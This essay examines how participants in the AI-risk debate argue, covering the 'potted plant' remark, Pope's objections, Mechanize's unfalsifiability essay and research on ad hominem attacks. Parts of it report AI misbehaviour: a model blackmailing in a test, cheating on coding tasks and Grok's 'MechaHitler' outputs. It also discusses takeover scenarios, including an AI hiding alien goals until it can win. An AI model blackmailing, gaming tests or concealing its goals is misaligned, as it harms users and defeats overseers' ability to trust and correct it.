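From this, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that no company has shown a plan that survives questioning, but a few weak plans can't establish that. To make it believable that rich companies would be so ill prepared, they say that companies that look incompetent at something outside their core business often are, and they give website passwords as an example. At 1,000 guesses a second, a machine would need about three days to find "Tr0ub4dor&3" but 550 years to find "correct horse battery staple", which is also easier to remember. The author of the old official guidelines apologised for them in 2017, yet banks were still demanding passwords like the first one in 2025.

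The example of banks' bad password rules shows that expert organisations can be foolish, but it only partly applies to AI companies. A bank loses little by having bad password rules, whereas an AI company's customers want a product that follows instructions, so solving part of the control problem helps it sell that product. Keeping control of a superintelligence, which no customer has yet bought, is much closer to the bank's passwords. The charge that the companies are "visibly incompetent" at computer security is backed by an example, a 2025 tool through which outsiders got ChatGPT to leak people's email, so readers can judge it more easily than the label "alchemist".

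Transformer's *Book Review* reports another line from Yudkowsky and Soares' book, that engineers who respect a problem do not talk the way these planners do. The line shifts the criticism from the plans to the people who made them. Optimists have made similar complaints about the book. Barnett and colleagues expected evidence and found "vague theoretical arguments, illustrated through lengthy parables and analogies". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, thought the book "marginally less condescending" than Yudkowsky and Soares' earlier writing but also less coherent, with premises left unexplained. Mowshowitz, however, found the parables and analogies clear and well chosen.

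Optimists have also used the comparison to alchemy in their own favor. *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* recalls that after a long run of failures, better equipment and systematic study turned alchemy into a real science. Alchemists never made gold, but they learned a great deal about materials. On this reading, "alchemy" describes an early stage of a science and is almost a compliment. The weakness of the comparison is that alchemists could fail for centuries and keep trying, while AI researchers could not if a failed attempt at superintelligence killed everyone.

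Yudkowsky and Soares call AI developers alchemists, and Lawfare has applied the same label to Yudkowsky. Its review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* compares his hopes for perfect health and immortality with the words of a character in an Anthony Powell novel, who calls eternal youth and riches the dream of the alchemist in every age. Yudkowsky and Soares's version has more content because it criticises how AI developers work, whereas the review mocks what Yudkowsky wants. But readers learn nothing about AI from the label alone.

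### The potted plant

The best-known complaint about Yudkowsky's manner concerns a remark that was not about optimists. In December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he asked effective altruists to tell him if his low opinion of Open Philanthropy was unfair. He believed that before ChatGPT the funder had relied on estimates that AI was some 30 years off and that the risk of ruin was below 10%. He asked whether anyone there with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the risk had ever controlled substantial money.

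He got some real answers. One person described a 2017 exercise in which staff of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford each plotted when they expected human-level AI. The eight median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a middle value of 2034, much sooner than Yudkowsky had thought people at Oxford expected.

Another person asked Yudkowsky what period he was interested in, and whether someone who says today that AI is less than 30 years away would count. "It would meet my criteria for being smarter than a potted plant, I suppose," Yudkowsky replied, and added that the harm had already been done. The questioner said he was confused, since he had only asked for a date range. Yudkowsky explained that he thought the post had already given one, and it had, three times. He counted only opinions from before ChatGPT, because they were easy to hold afterwards. The questioner thanked him.

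In a LessWrong post titled *Why does Eliezer make abrasive public comments*, a reader who said he loved Yudkowsky's work asked whether there was a strategy behind such comments. He wrote that when he recommended Yudkowsky's book, people's opinion of Yudkowsky affected whether they would read it. As an example of an abrasive comment, he said Yudkowsky had described effective altruists who shortened their timelines only after ChatGPT as having "the intelligence of a houseplant".

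Yudkowsky replied that he had said a short timeline in 2025 "only demonstrated more intelligence than a potted plant", and that a reader who could not see how drastically that differed should ask a language model to explain it. He wrote that "being very polite about the house burning down wasn't working", and that being less polite might not work either, "but it takes less time". He said the main plan was for other people to address such audiences, and he saw a plausible benefit in one person saying it straight. He also said that he was tired, and that if he weren't rude he would be silent.

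He was right that he had been misquoted, and the reader apologised. He had said "smarter than a plant", not "as smart as a plant". But the original is still insulting, just as "he can probably tie his own shoes" insults a job applicant while crediting him with a skill. The reader pointed out that the remark stood at −43 votes and was the only comment in its thread with a negative score. The reader guessed that people listen for whether a speaker ranks them low, and that any comparison with something stupid triggers this reaction. He had found the advice about the language model insulting for the same reason.

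The sneer did not save time either. "Only before ChatGPT" would have answered the question in three words. Instead, the questioner had to ask again, and Yudkowsky had to write several paragraphs and then defend himself on another site.

The people offended in this episode had moved towards Yudkowsky's opinion, and many had donated to AI safety or made it their career. One participant complained that he "insults his allies", and another answered that he doesn't regard effective altruists as allies. Either way, the episode is evidence of how he treats people close to his own position, not of contempt for optimists, though the excuses his readers made for it would also excuse insulting optimists.

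### Defences of contempt

One defender argued that not suffering fools gladly punishes people who waste a writer's time or misunderstand him on purpose. People who lose status for misreading someone will read him more carefully. The same defender admitted that the risk of losing status is also a reason not to engage at all. The punishment worked badly here, because the potted-plant questioner had missed a detail and wasn't twisting anything. It also only works on people who care what Yudkowsky thinks of them, who are mostly safety advocates, so it deters his allies more than it deters an optimist like LeCun.

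Yudkowsky defended his bluntness by saying that politeness had failed. A supporter added that it has made more people engage with the idea that AI will by default cause extinction. That may be so, but ChatGPT arrived in the same years, and Yudkowsky himself says it changed which opinions people could hold without losing status. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the effect came from his change of tone. Readers also disagreed about how polite he had been before. One recalled asking Yudkowsky for his timelines over lunch ten years earlier, and said he blew a raspberry and fell asleep. Another, discussing one of his dialogues from 2021, thought he had taken care in his older writing not to insult people directly.

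The man who started the LessWrong discussion had by then come to accept strong language about the danger, because he had seen it help others. He was still puzzled that Yudkowsky used extra words to raise his own status or lower someone else's. The danger justifies sounding the alarm, but it doesn't explain those extra words.

A related defence is that Yudkowsky has to keep reminding people he was right, because those who once called his warnings science fiction call them obvious now that the technology has arrived, and only a reminder will make them take the next warning seriously. The reply on LessWrong was that "I told you so" makes it harder for people to change their minds, because they have to accept a humiliation along with the conclusion. An advocate who says "I told you so" also has to count what Yudkowsky got wrong. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's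 AI Risk Estimates*, looked through his older work and formed the impression that his early dramatic beliefs about technology had turned out wrong.

The boldest suggestion was that some people deserve public contempt. Its proposer imagined a car salesman who lies to desperate customers, attacks anyone who confronts him, and moves to another town when he has to. Showing contempt for his business warns other people away and invites them to join in. Contempt is reasonable toward the salesman because he knows the cars are bad, and it could be reasonable toward an executive caught hiding a test result. It isn't reasonable toward LeCun, who said in public what he thought companies would do and was mistaken, or toward an e/acc supporter who believes that AI will be kind.

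Even where contempt is deserved, it informs only people who already trust the speaker. Someone replied that few readers can follow Yudkowsky's reasoning, and that he would hardly want "a crowd of potplants" imitating his scorn without his understanding. Contempt may instead make outsiders doubt the speaker. One reader of the 2021 dialogue, in which a foolish character loses to a wise one, thought the author was more likely to be misdescribing his opponents than so many clever people were to be making such stupid mistakes, so he trusted the rest of the piece less. He did not endorse this as an argument, but plenty of people reason that way.

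A movement may need "the firebrands" as well as "the bridge-builders", as one commenter put it. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that some people might be turned off, but that someone "just has to say what's actually happening". In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander describes the same division. Incrementalists want to stay on good terms with industry and government, while Yudkowsky's institute thinks the public is sick of careful phrasing. Alexander observes that each side says what it believes and also thinks its own manner is better publicity.

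Dividing the work between blunt advocates and diplomats is sensible, and it justifies speaking frankly about extinction but not belittling people. Audiences also don't distinguish between the two groups. Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky the "central figure" of the safety community, so when he is rude, the diplomats have to explain it.

### Sneering back

Most advocates who mock an optimist can say that the optimist insulted their side first. Jezos had treated his critics with contempt long before Mowshowitz wrote "This guy", and Andreessen had already called safety advocates an apocalypse cult.

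When a reader on LessWrong answered Yudkowsky's condescension with "no shit Sherlock", another user told him that he was doing what he criticised. A third user disagreed, using game theory. Suppose a sneer earns its author 1 point of applause and takes 2 from its target. If both people stay courteous, each gets 0. If only one sneers, that person gets 1 and the target gets −2. If the target sneers back, both get −1. Sneering back reduces the target's loss by a point and wipes out the first person's gain, whereas the first sneer broke an arrangement that was better for both. So the first sneer is worse, and the response is defensive.

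The argument for retaliating is sound between two people who both remember who started the quarrel, but it is harder to apply to camps. A safety advocate who answers Andreessen by mocking "optimists" also insults Quintin Pope and Melanie Mitchell, who had not sneered at her, so to them she started it. Each camp can also find an earlier insult and will date the quarrel from there. Retaliation is therefore easiest to defend when it is aimed at the person who gave the offence and stops when he does. Even then, it doesn't answer his argument. If Andreessen calls the fear of AI a category error and an advocate replies only that he is a clown, her retaliation may be fair, but she has not explained how a machine without life could pursue a goal.

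The effect of mockery also depends on the speaker's standing. Another user in the same dispute wrote that prestigious members who condescend to obscure ones don't promote the same norms as obscure members who are impertinent to prestigious ones. The obscure member risks being ignored, while the famous writer teaches everyone watching how to treat newcomers. Yudkowsky outranks nearly everybody on LessWrong, which grew up around his essays, so a jibe there does him little harm and his target a lot. He has less power than Andreessen, whose firm has billions of dollars to invest, and people with less power have long used mockery against those with more.

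But other people usually read these exchanges too. A student who half agrees with Andreessen and has never insulted anyone reads the same post and sees Yudkowsky as a famous author who thinks people like her are stupid.

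## Replies that avoid the optimist's argument

A sneer shows readers that the speaker doesn't intend to answer. Deflection is harder to notice, because a reply can be polite, accurate and long without answering the objection. It is also harder to condemn, because a prominent safety advocate receives more criticism than anyone could answer, and refuting a criticism can take much longer than writing it.

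### When a deflection is legitimate

Suppose Dunn, the invented engineer, argues again that developers can keep control of AI because they can inspect and retrain it. A safety advocate tells him to come back when he has read the literature. Reading lists save people in technical fields from repeatedly explaining the basics, and Dunn may be raising an objection that someone answered years ago. But she should be able to tell him where, for example "Chapter 4 deals with retraining," so that he doesn't have to guess which of several hundred essays contains the reply, or whether any does. A reviewer in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is somewhat more specific, calling one critic's arguments "not new and well-answered" by the reasoning behind the book, but concedes that readers may not easily find the answers in its text.

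She might instead demand that Dunn prove AI safe. That is a reasonable rule for policy, just as drug companies have to run trials before they sell a drug. But if she says the chance of extinction is 90%, she still has to give reasons for that number. An optimist who says only that nobody has proved AI dangerous shifts the burden of proof in the same way.

She could also avoid Dunn's argument by refuting somebody with sillier views, perhaps an accelerationist who would be glad to see machines replace people. Bad arguments are worth refuting when many people believe them, and Marc Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster probably reached far more readers than any technical essay. But if she refutes it, she should say that she is answering Andreessen and should not claim that the optimists have lost.

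A safety advocate can fairly turn to Dunn's tone if he has made conversation impossible, and to his credentials if he asks readers to take his word. She may also say that no informed person agrees with him. This saves time when it is true, as it is of people who think the Earth is flat, but if some informed people do agree with him, she has avoided answering them.

An advocate can also say that she has no time to read her critics. That is honest, but she can't then fairly complain that nobody engages with her arguments.

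### Pope's objections to Yudkowsky

In early 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the Bankless podcast that AI would almost certainly end humanity. Some listeners remarked that optimists tended not to engage with his specific arguments. Pope (2023) set out to do so in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, which objects to the interview's claims in order. He described himself as an "alignment insider" and estimated the chance of doom at around 5%, higher than the 1% he and Nora Belrose gave later.

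Pope's main target was Yudkowsky's analogy with evolution. Evolution selected humans only for passing on their genes, yet humans ended up wanting other things, such as ice cream. Yudkowsky concludes that training an AI towards a goal won't make it want that goal. Pope replied that evolution could shape only the brain's learning rules and reward circuits, never a person's values directly, and that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to value. He compared this to steering a plane to a particular airport when you can choose only the shape of its fuselage at takeoff. But he argued that developers adjust an AI's values and thinking directly, and that the AI will already have a concept of human values. People like ice cream because eating it triggers a reward, so Pope's lesson was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", though he admitted that this isn't easy.

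Pope also disputed Yudkowsky's picture of a vast space of possible minds in which human-like ones are rare. He suggested that the range of minds developers might actually build is roughly proportional to

(learning processes) × (sets of training data) × (variation between training runs).

He argued that all three are small because few learning methods work well, developers train mostly on human text, and separate runs of the same method give similar results.

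Yudkowsky's comment under Pope's post began "This is kinda long." He asked which part was "the strongest foot you could put forward", in case he had time to engage with one part as a sample of whether the post would hold up against a reply. He also shared another commenter's confusion about why Pope had answered an obviously simplified, off-the-cuff podcast instead of the more detailed arguments elsewhere.

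Pope said he was surest that Yudkowsky was wrong about whether current AI improves itself, but he most wanted a reply to his argument about evolution. Yudkowsky replied about self-improvement, saying that Pope had completely misunderstood him and that he had meant only that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time someone runs it. Pope said this reading had never occurred to him, thanked Yudkowsky, and added the correction to his post, along with his reasons for thinking the corrected argument still failed. Yudkowsky did not discuss evolution in that exchange.

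Asking a critic for a sample objection is a reasonable way to ration time, and Yudkowsky kept to the terms he had offered. But the sample can mislead, because a critic's most confident objection may not be the one his conclusion depends on. Pope's optimism rested much more on his argument about evolution than on whether GPT-4 learns while it runs. A better question, and just as short, would have been "Which objection, if I answered it, would most change your mind?"

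The complaint about the podcast was weaker. Yudkowsky advised anyone who wanted to engage with his ideas to pick one item from "A List of Lethalities", which gives his reasons to expect disaster. Pope had done that seven months earlier, in a post on item 16, which makes the argument from evolution. By Pope's count, that post had drawn fewer than 5% of the comments that the podcast post received in a day.

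Yudkowsky's defenders pointed out that he had debated his views at length with Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, so he could expect to learn little from one more critic. One of them wrote that refusing to answer every careful criticism is different from refusing to engage with careful critics. Someone on the other side argued that Yudkowsky should not tell people to read a stack of long articles before disagreeing and then dismiss a man who had read them. He added that Yudkowsky should not recommend policies that raise the risk of war, even nuclear war, while ignoring serious people who explain why they think those policies unnecessary. The second objection is stronger, because Yudkowsky had proposed that states enforce a ban with air strikes if necessary, and people who ask others to accept a risk of war owe their critics more time than people who only offer an opinion.

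The fullest answer came from another LessWrong user, Vaniver, who went through the post point by point in a long series of comments. Vaniver granted that Yudkowsky had been wrong to assume that a well-known method of training image generators must have failed on the first attempt. On ice cream, he argued that a learner can't work out from examples which of two rules its teacher intends if both rules fit every example. "Seek nutritious food" and "seek whatever tastes sweet and fatty" both fit nearly everything our ancestors ate, and the two rules conflicted only when someone invented ice cream. Another commenter applied this to Pope's advice, arguing that developers can't withhold a reward for a bad action that never came up in training.

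Pope later returned and promised to answer the outstanding comments within about two weeks. He and Vaniver agreed that if an AI already has bad goals, its makers must treat it as an opponent, but they still disagreed about how likely training is to produce such an AI. Another reader reports that Yudkowsky called Vaniver's answers "pretty decent", and endorsing someone else's answers is a legitimate way to delegate.

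Pope did get a serious reply, though most of it came from someone other than Yudkowsky, whom he was criticising. Yudkowsky's two complaints, about the length and the podcast, did not answer Pope's criticism.

### A theory that makes no predictions

In November 2025, Matthew Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize attacked the case for doom, taking Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to a standard statement of it. They say they don't expect direct evidence of a hostile superintelligence, since no such system exists. But they argue that if a theory about how training works predicts disaster in future systems, it should also predict something observers could check in present ones. Otherwise, they write, "it is functionally unfalsifiable".

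Barnett and colleagues then examine the best evidence they can find in the book's online appendix, which lists six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, cheating on coding tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human vices, so the list fits a theory of human drives better. They also object to Yudkowsky and Soares discounting good behaviour on the grounds that companies trained the models to sound friendly. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office.

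A small calculation shows how far each side is right. Suppose that an AI with alien goals misbehaves in 1% of its conversations and an AI with decent goals in 0.1%. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats conversations as independent. Then

new odds of alien goals = old odds × (chance of the behaviour if alien / chance if decent).

One bad conversation multiplies the odds by 1/0.1, or 10, while one friendly conversation multiplies them by 99/99.9, or about 0.99. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore justified in giving a bad conversation far more weight than a friendly one. But about 250 friendly conversations would cancel one bad one, and millions of people talk to AIs every day. The overall effect on the odds depends on how often AIs misbehave, and neither side had said beforehand what rate its theory predicted.

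Yudkowsky and Soares might answer that an AI with alien goals would behave well until it could win. In that case, it would misbehave no more often today than a decent AI, so neither friendly conversations nor Grok calling itself MechaHitler would be evidence about an AI's goals. If they count the MechaHitler episode as evidence of alien goals, they also have to count friendly conversations as evidence of decent ones.

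Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem, because their theory of "human drives" can explain nearly any incident. Humans have done almost everything bad that a chatbot trained on human text could say. S.K.'s passage-by-passage reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, suggests behaviour that fits the theory badly. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals, and Claude models left to talk to each other drifted into what observers called "spiritual bliss". If Barnett and colleagues don't consider this behaviour alien, they should say what behaviour they would consider alien.

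When Vasco Grilo reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, a commenter accused it of insisting that "only a certain form of evidence" counts. The commenter linked to LessWrong's entry on logical rudeness, a term for ways of arguing that protect a speaker from an argument without answering it. Grilo, who said he had not read the book, asked what other evidence the commenter had in mind. The commenter replied by quoting the essay's complaints about missing "empirical evidence".

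Another participant explained the objection better, saying that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic because the behaviour they describe shouldn't appear until systems are very capable. If an argument concludes that a future machine would be dangerous, replying that "there's no empirical evidence" doesn't show which step is wrong. And when researchers produce a small example in the laboratory, critics often dismiss it as artificial.

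A theory can justify a prediction before the event, as when an engineer calculates that a bridge will collapse under a full load. But the accusation doesn't fit this essay, because Barnett and colleagues spend a whole section answering the book's theory with an argument that readers can check for mistakes. Like Pope, they argue that natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds little of what a brain contains, while training adjusts every number in the network. They say training is closer to upbringing, and that someone raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

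One commenter made the good objection that developers adjust a model's weights only through a scoring and updating rule simple enough to fit easily into DNA, so their control is less precise than it sounds. S.K. made a weak objection to the optimist's example about lending, citing a Theodore Dreiser novel in which a man must choose between scandal and murder.

S.K. gave a better reply about Grok. Barnett and colleagues had argued that strange responses to deliberately hostile inputs are weak evidence about ordinary use. S.K. pointed out that Grok's "MechaHitler" responses came after an employee wrote an instruction to steer its politics, and that nobody had been trying to break it.

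They also disagree over whether engineers get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on one that could. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stage in which AIs are like Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which couldn't take over the world. They think engineers will find and fix faults during that stage, and their evidence is that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. S.K. replied with the plot of *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which the researchers fail to notice that a model's goals have gone wrong. A story can show how something might happen, but Barnett and colleagues had already complained about stories.

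A commenter on LessWrong answered more directly that, however gradual the progress, there will be a first AI with a real opportunity to disempower people, and lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to it. Barnett and colleagues do not resolve this problem. They also assume that superintelligent AIs would be acceptable if they were morally similar to humans, though several readers replied that a human with that much power would be frightening enough.

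The safety side leaves a larger gap, because none of the essay's critics answered its central question of what observation of today's systems would make Yudkowsky and Soares less worried. Yudkowsky has said elsewhere that endpoints are easier to predict than the path to them. That can be true, since anyone can predict that an ice cube in a hot pan will melt without knowing what shapes it will pass through. But people trust that prediction because they have watched ice melt, and nobody has watched a superintelligence. A writer who shares the founders' optimism agrees, in *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, that the arguments for doom are unfalsifiable, but adds that "This does not mean they're wrong." The failure to answer should therefore lower a reader's confidence in anyone who claims near-certainty, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero.

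Some people avoided the essay altogether. On LessWrong, a commenter guessed that nobody had discussed it because Mechanize's founders had used bad arguments to defend their company, which he said was linked to grants from the safety funder Open Philanthropy. When someone asked for a source, he conceded that Open Philanthropy had not knowingly supported Mechanize. It had supported the research institute where two of the founders used to work. He said he was less interested in engaging with people who make dishonest arguments. Dishonesty is a reason to check the founders' facts carefully, but their argument about genomes and training doesn't depend on their honesty.

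### Soares on informed opinion

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) urges safety advocates to state their concerns without embarrassment. A reader warned in the comments that audiences distrust appeals to tiny probabilities of huge disasters. Soares replied that he doesn't think "most anyone who's studied the issues at hand", including people who disagree with him quite a lot, believes the chance of danger is "really small". He thought advocates who believe the danger is substantial should stop appealing to tiny probabilities.

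A reader replied that Soares's supporting link seemed to leave out Pope and other optimists, who have written about Yudkowsky's arguments in detail. He recalled that Pope's p(doom) was about 1%. A second reader said the claim was wrong and that he had met educated sceptics whose p(doom) was 1% or lower. He added that Soares could delete the sentence, since his point didn't need it. Soares answered that he had written "most anyone" rather than "anyone" because there were exceptions.

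Soares's answer is fair as a matter of wording. He could also have argued that 1% isn't "really small" when it amounts to 80 million expected deaths. One reviewer of his book, who considers himself a rosy optimist by the standards of people who have looked into the topic, puts the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6% and still thinks the world should do much more about it. Field's survey also gives Soares some support, since the least worried experts were the least familiar with AI safety concepts.

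That pattern can arise even if the arguments persuade only half the people who hear them. In a hypothetical group of 100 experts who read a summary of the case for doom, 50 find it convincing. Of those 50, 40 go on to study the subject because it now seems urgent. Only 5 of the other 50 do, because few people spend years on a danger they don't believe in. Of the 45 who have "studied the issues", 40 are worried, or 89%. Optimists who do study the subject may also leave the places where safety advocates would meet them, and Pope had left LessWrong by then.

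A majority among the people who stayed is therefore weak evidence. The five who studied the case and still rejected it are an advocate's most useful critics, and if she says that nobody who studied it disagrees, her audience has no reason to read them. An optimist who says that serious machine-learning engineers don't believe in doom makes the same mistake by ignoring Geoffrey Hinton.

### Leaving out the benefits

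Optimists also complain that safety advocates list the harms AI might cause and omit its possible benefits. Barnett makes a version of this complaint when he says that people who would delay powerful AI are risking lives too. A warning doesn't always have to be balanced, but an advocate who proposes a policy with drawbacks should state them, because her audience has to decide whether to accept them.

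The best-known proposal to slow AI is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It opens by warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Its last paragraph begins "Humanity can enjoy a flourishing future with AI" and describes a period in which people benefit from the systems they already have. The letter therefore acknowledges the benefits of AI, but it doesn't discuss the downsides of a six-month pause.

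If AI ended all death on the day it arrived, which is the assumption most favourable to haste, a six-month delay would lead to about 30 million deaths, or 0.375% of the world's population. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 50% would need the pause to remove only 0.75% of that risk for it to prevent as many expected deaths as it causes. At a 1% risk, the pause would have to remove more than a third of it, and a person with that estimate would want to know how six months could achieve so much. The letter's supporters could have answered this, perhaps by rejecting the assumption, since few people expect the next model to end death. A signatory who had done this calculation would also have seen why Pope and Belrose might refuse to sign without being careless about human life.

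S.K. mentions the benefits but doesn't weigh them. S.K. writes that if superintelligence had a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of establishing utopia, nobody should build it until the chance of genocide is "negligible". By the same arithmetic, people now alive would gain from waiting up to about 27 years, so S.K. should say how long it would take to make the risk negligible.

Andreessen counts the people who would die because of a delay but not those a slower and safer approach might save.

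## Whether hostile language persuades

An insult in the AI debate reaches at least four audiences, and it can work on one and fail with another. The first is the optimist it describes, along with people who share his view. Undecided readers may think less of him or of the writer. Legislators have to decide which campaigners to trust. The writer's own supporters may enjoy the remark and pass it on.

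Psychologists and political scientists have run many experiments on personal attacks, mostly with scientists and politicians as the targets. The experiments show fairly clearly that undecided readers doubt a speaker's claims when told he has a financial interest, but that insulting him does little to change their beliefs and makes the attacker look worse.

Researchers usually report the size of such effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. At 0.5, the average person in one group scores higher than about 69% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

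### Accusations of interest

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, gave people short scientific claims from named researchers, such as a Dr. Martinez's claim that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The topics were invented or obscure so that participants wouldn't already have firm opinions. Each participant read six claims alone and six with an added sentence attacking the study, the scientist or both, then rated every claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The table shows how much each kind of attack lowered belief, measured in *d* against the same claim's average rating without an attack.

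| What the extra sentence said | 439 students | 199 adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| The scientist made up data in this study | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| The scientist made up data in an earlier paper | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| The scientist had a financial interest in the result | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.05 | 0.06 |
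| Colleagues consider the scientist sloppy | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Barnes and colleagues found that a scientist's financial interest lowered belief about as much as a flaw in the study did. They had expected criticism of the research to do more damage than criticism of the person alone. Made-up data, which discredits both the research and the scientist, lowered belief no more than a flaw alone. The two attacks on competence had no reliable effect. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people worry more about whether a scientist is honest and well-meaning than about how competent he is.

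"Dunn holds shares in an AI company" resembles the sentence about money. Calling Dunn unserious, or calling developers alchemists, is closer to calling a scientist sloppy, which barely changed anyone's opinion. On this evidence, mentioning an optimist's investments would weaken his credibility with strangers more than insulting his intelligence would.

But the experiment gave participants only the scientist's word, so it was reasonable for them to care who paid him. A reader who can follow an argument, such as Quintin Pope's about evolution, might not reject it on learning that its author has shares. The accusation was also sober. Nobody called Dr. Martinez a shill. He was accused of having been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years, which he could have confirmed or denied if he had been given a chance to reply.

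Accusing someone of a conflict of interest lowers belief in their claim whether or not the claim is true. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites allege conflicts of interest in medicine, and suspect that this helps the sites persuade readers. Marc Andreessen's "paid to be doomers" is the same kind of accusation, so any argument that safety advocates may use the tactic because it works would also allow him to use it.

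The second experiment repeated the first with older and more varied participants and found the same pattern. Barnes and his co-authors have called for further tests with different materials and methods. A newer experiment, *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, examined the critic's interests and expertise instead. Participants rated their trust in a scientist whose claim a critic disputed. Trust averaged 6.32 when the critic had a vested interest and 6.05 when the critic had none, a small effect (*d* = 0.15) that appeared only among people who knew more about science. The critic's expertise had a larger effect (*d* = 0.39). Trust in the scientist averaged 6.54 when the critic was an expert in an unrelated field and 5.83 when the critic was an expert in the relevant one.

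A safety advocate who disputes an optimist's claim is in the critic's position. If the result carries over to AI, a salary from a campaign group slightly reduces her credibility with well-informed readers, and a lack of technical knowledge reduces it more. Professional audiences may judge differently. Barnes and colleagues mention a study in which scientists judged a researcher's credibility much more by his methods than by his funding.

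### Insults before an undecided audience

*Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) reports four experiments with 3,226 Americans. Participants read an invented social media exchange in which one person spread misinformation and another rebutted it with facts. Three experiments were about vaccination against a made-up disease, and the fourth was about genetically modified food. Either writer could be neutral or hostile, and in some versions nobody answered the misinformation. Participants reported their attitudes and intentions before and after reading.

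Schmid and Werner found that most effects of hostility on persuasion were smaller than *d* = 0.2, which they had chosen as the smallest difference worth caring about. They had expected hostility to make people less persuasive. Misinformation still did harm when its author was rude, and a hostile rebuttal still protected readers better than no rebuttal did. However, hostility consistently made a message seem less competent.

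This is the best evidence for Eliezer Yudkowsky's defence that if he weren't rude he would be silent. If those are his only choices, a rude answer serves readers better than none. But the hostile rebuttals in the experiment contained the same kind of facts as the polite ones, whereas a post that only insults gives readers no facts to be persuaded by.

The comparison with vaccines also favours the person who rebuts, because settled science supports a defender of vaccines, whereas the future of AI is in dispute. Readers of arguments about AI may therefore depend more on their impression of the speaker. Each participant read only one exchange. Someone who writes in public for twenty years may seem slightly less competent after each one, but an experiment of this kind could not measure that.

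*The Dr. House Effect* reports an experiment in which impolite experts persuaded people more than polite ones did (*d* = 0.41), although participants thought the polite versions showed more competence. Impoliteness gave non-experts no such advantage. The experiment had fewer than 100 participants, and the reported *p* value of 0.040 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. However, two earlier experiments in the series showed the same difference between experts and non-experts.

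If the effect is real, it would help a safety advocate only with people who already accept her as an expert. Geoffrey Hinton could perhaps be rude without becoming less persuasive, but optimists dispute the expertise of most campaigners.

### What politicians gain by attacking

The largest body of evidence concerns election campaigns. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) combined 111 studies. After correction for sampling and measurement error, attacks lowered people's liking for the target by 0.14 and for the attacker by 0.21. People remembered negative advertisements better than positive ones (0.35) and learned slightly more from them (0.07). The effect on votes was close to zero, at −0.02 for intended votes and −0.04 for actual votes, with a minus sign meaning the attacker lost support.

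The figures for target and attacker suggest that attackers end up worse off than their targets, but they come from different sets of studies. The combined result of ten studies that compared the two candidates directly also showed a loss for the attacker, but was too imprecise to rule out a gain. The safer conclusion is that attacking a rival wins no votes on average. Lau and colleagues found the same for challengers as for incumbents, which matters here because campaigners against a rich industry might think that underdogs have more to gain from attacking.

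"Negative" also covers more than insults, because Lau and colleagues mostly accepted each study's own definition. An accurate advertisement about a rival's voting record could count alongside an attack on his marriage. Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows* reports that later research has generally confirmed their result, and that any damage to the target tends to be short-lived and confined to small groups. Campaigns have kept paying for attacks, which accounted for 69% of the $2.1 billion spent on political advertising in 2022.

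Frimer and Skitka (2018), in *The Montagu Principle*, studied incivility by tracking the approval of Congress and President Trump over time, then running four experiments with 4,837 people. The experiments used real exchanges between Trump and his adversaries and a speech by an invented politician. Uncivil remarks damaged the speaker's reputation by making the speaker seem less warm. They had little effect on the reputation of the person attacked or on who seemed to have won the exchange. Pacific Standard's *Are Trump’s Tweets Self-Defeating?* quotes the two as saying that uncivil politicians "gain no advantage in how people perceive their opponents".

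An audience's reaction to an insult also depends on the speaker's reputation and the tone of the debate. Vargiu, Nai and Garzia (2026), in *Incivility Does Not Exist*, presented 1,884 Americans with fictional candidates who insulted or ridiculed an opponent. They had predicted that people would be more lenient towards candidates known for aggression, and in campaigns where everyone was rude, because nobody would be surprised. People were harsher in both cases. How much they punished a candidate depended partly on how uncivil they found the attack. An advocate known for scorn, writing in an already hostile debate, should therefore expect outsiders to judge her next insult more severely than her first.

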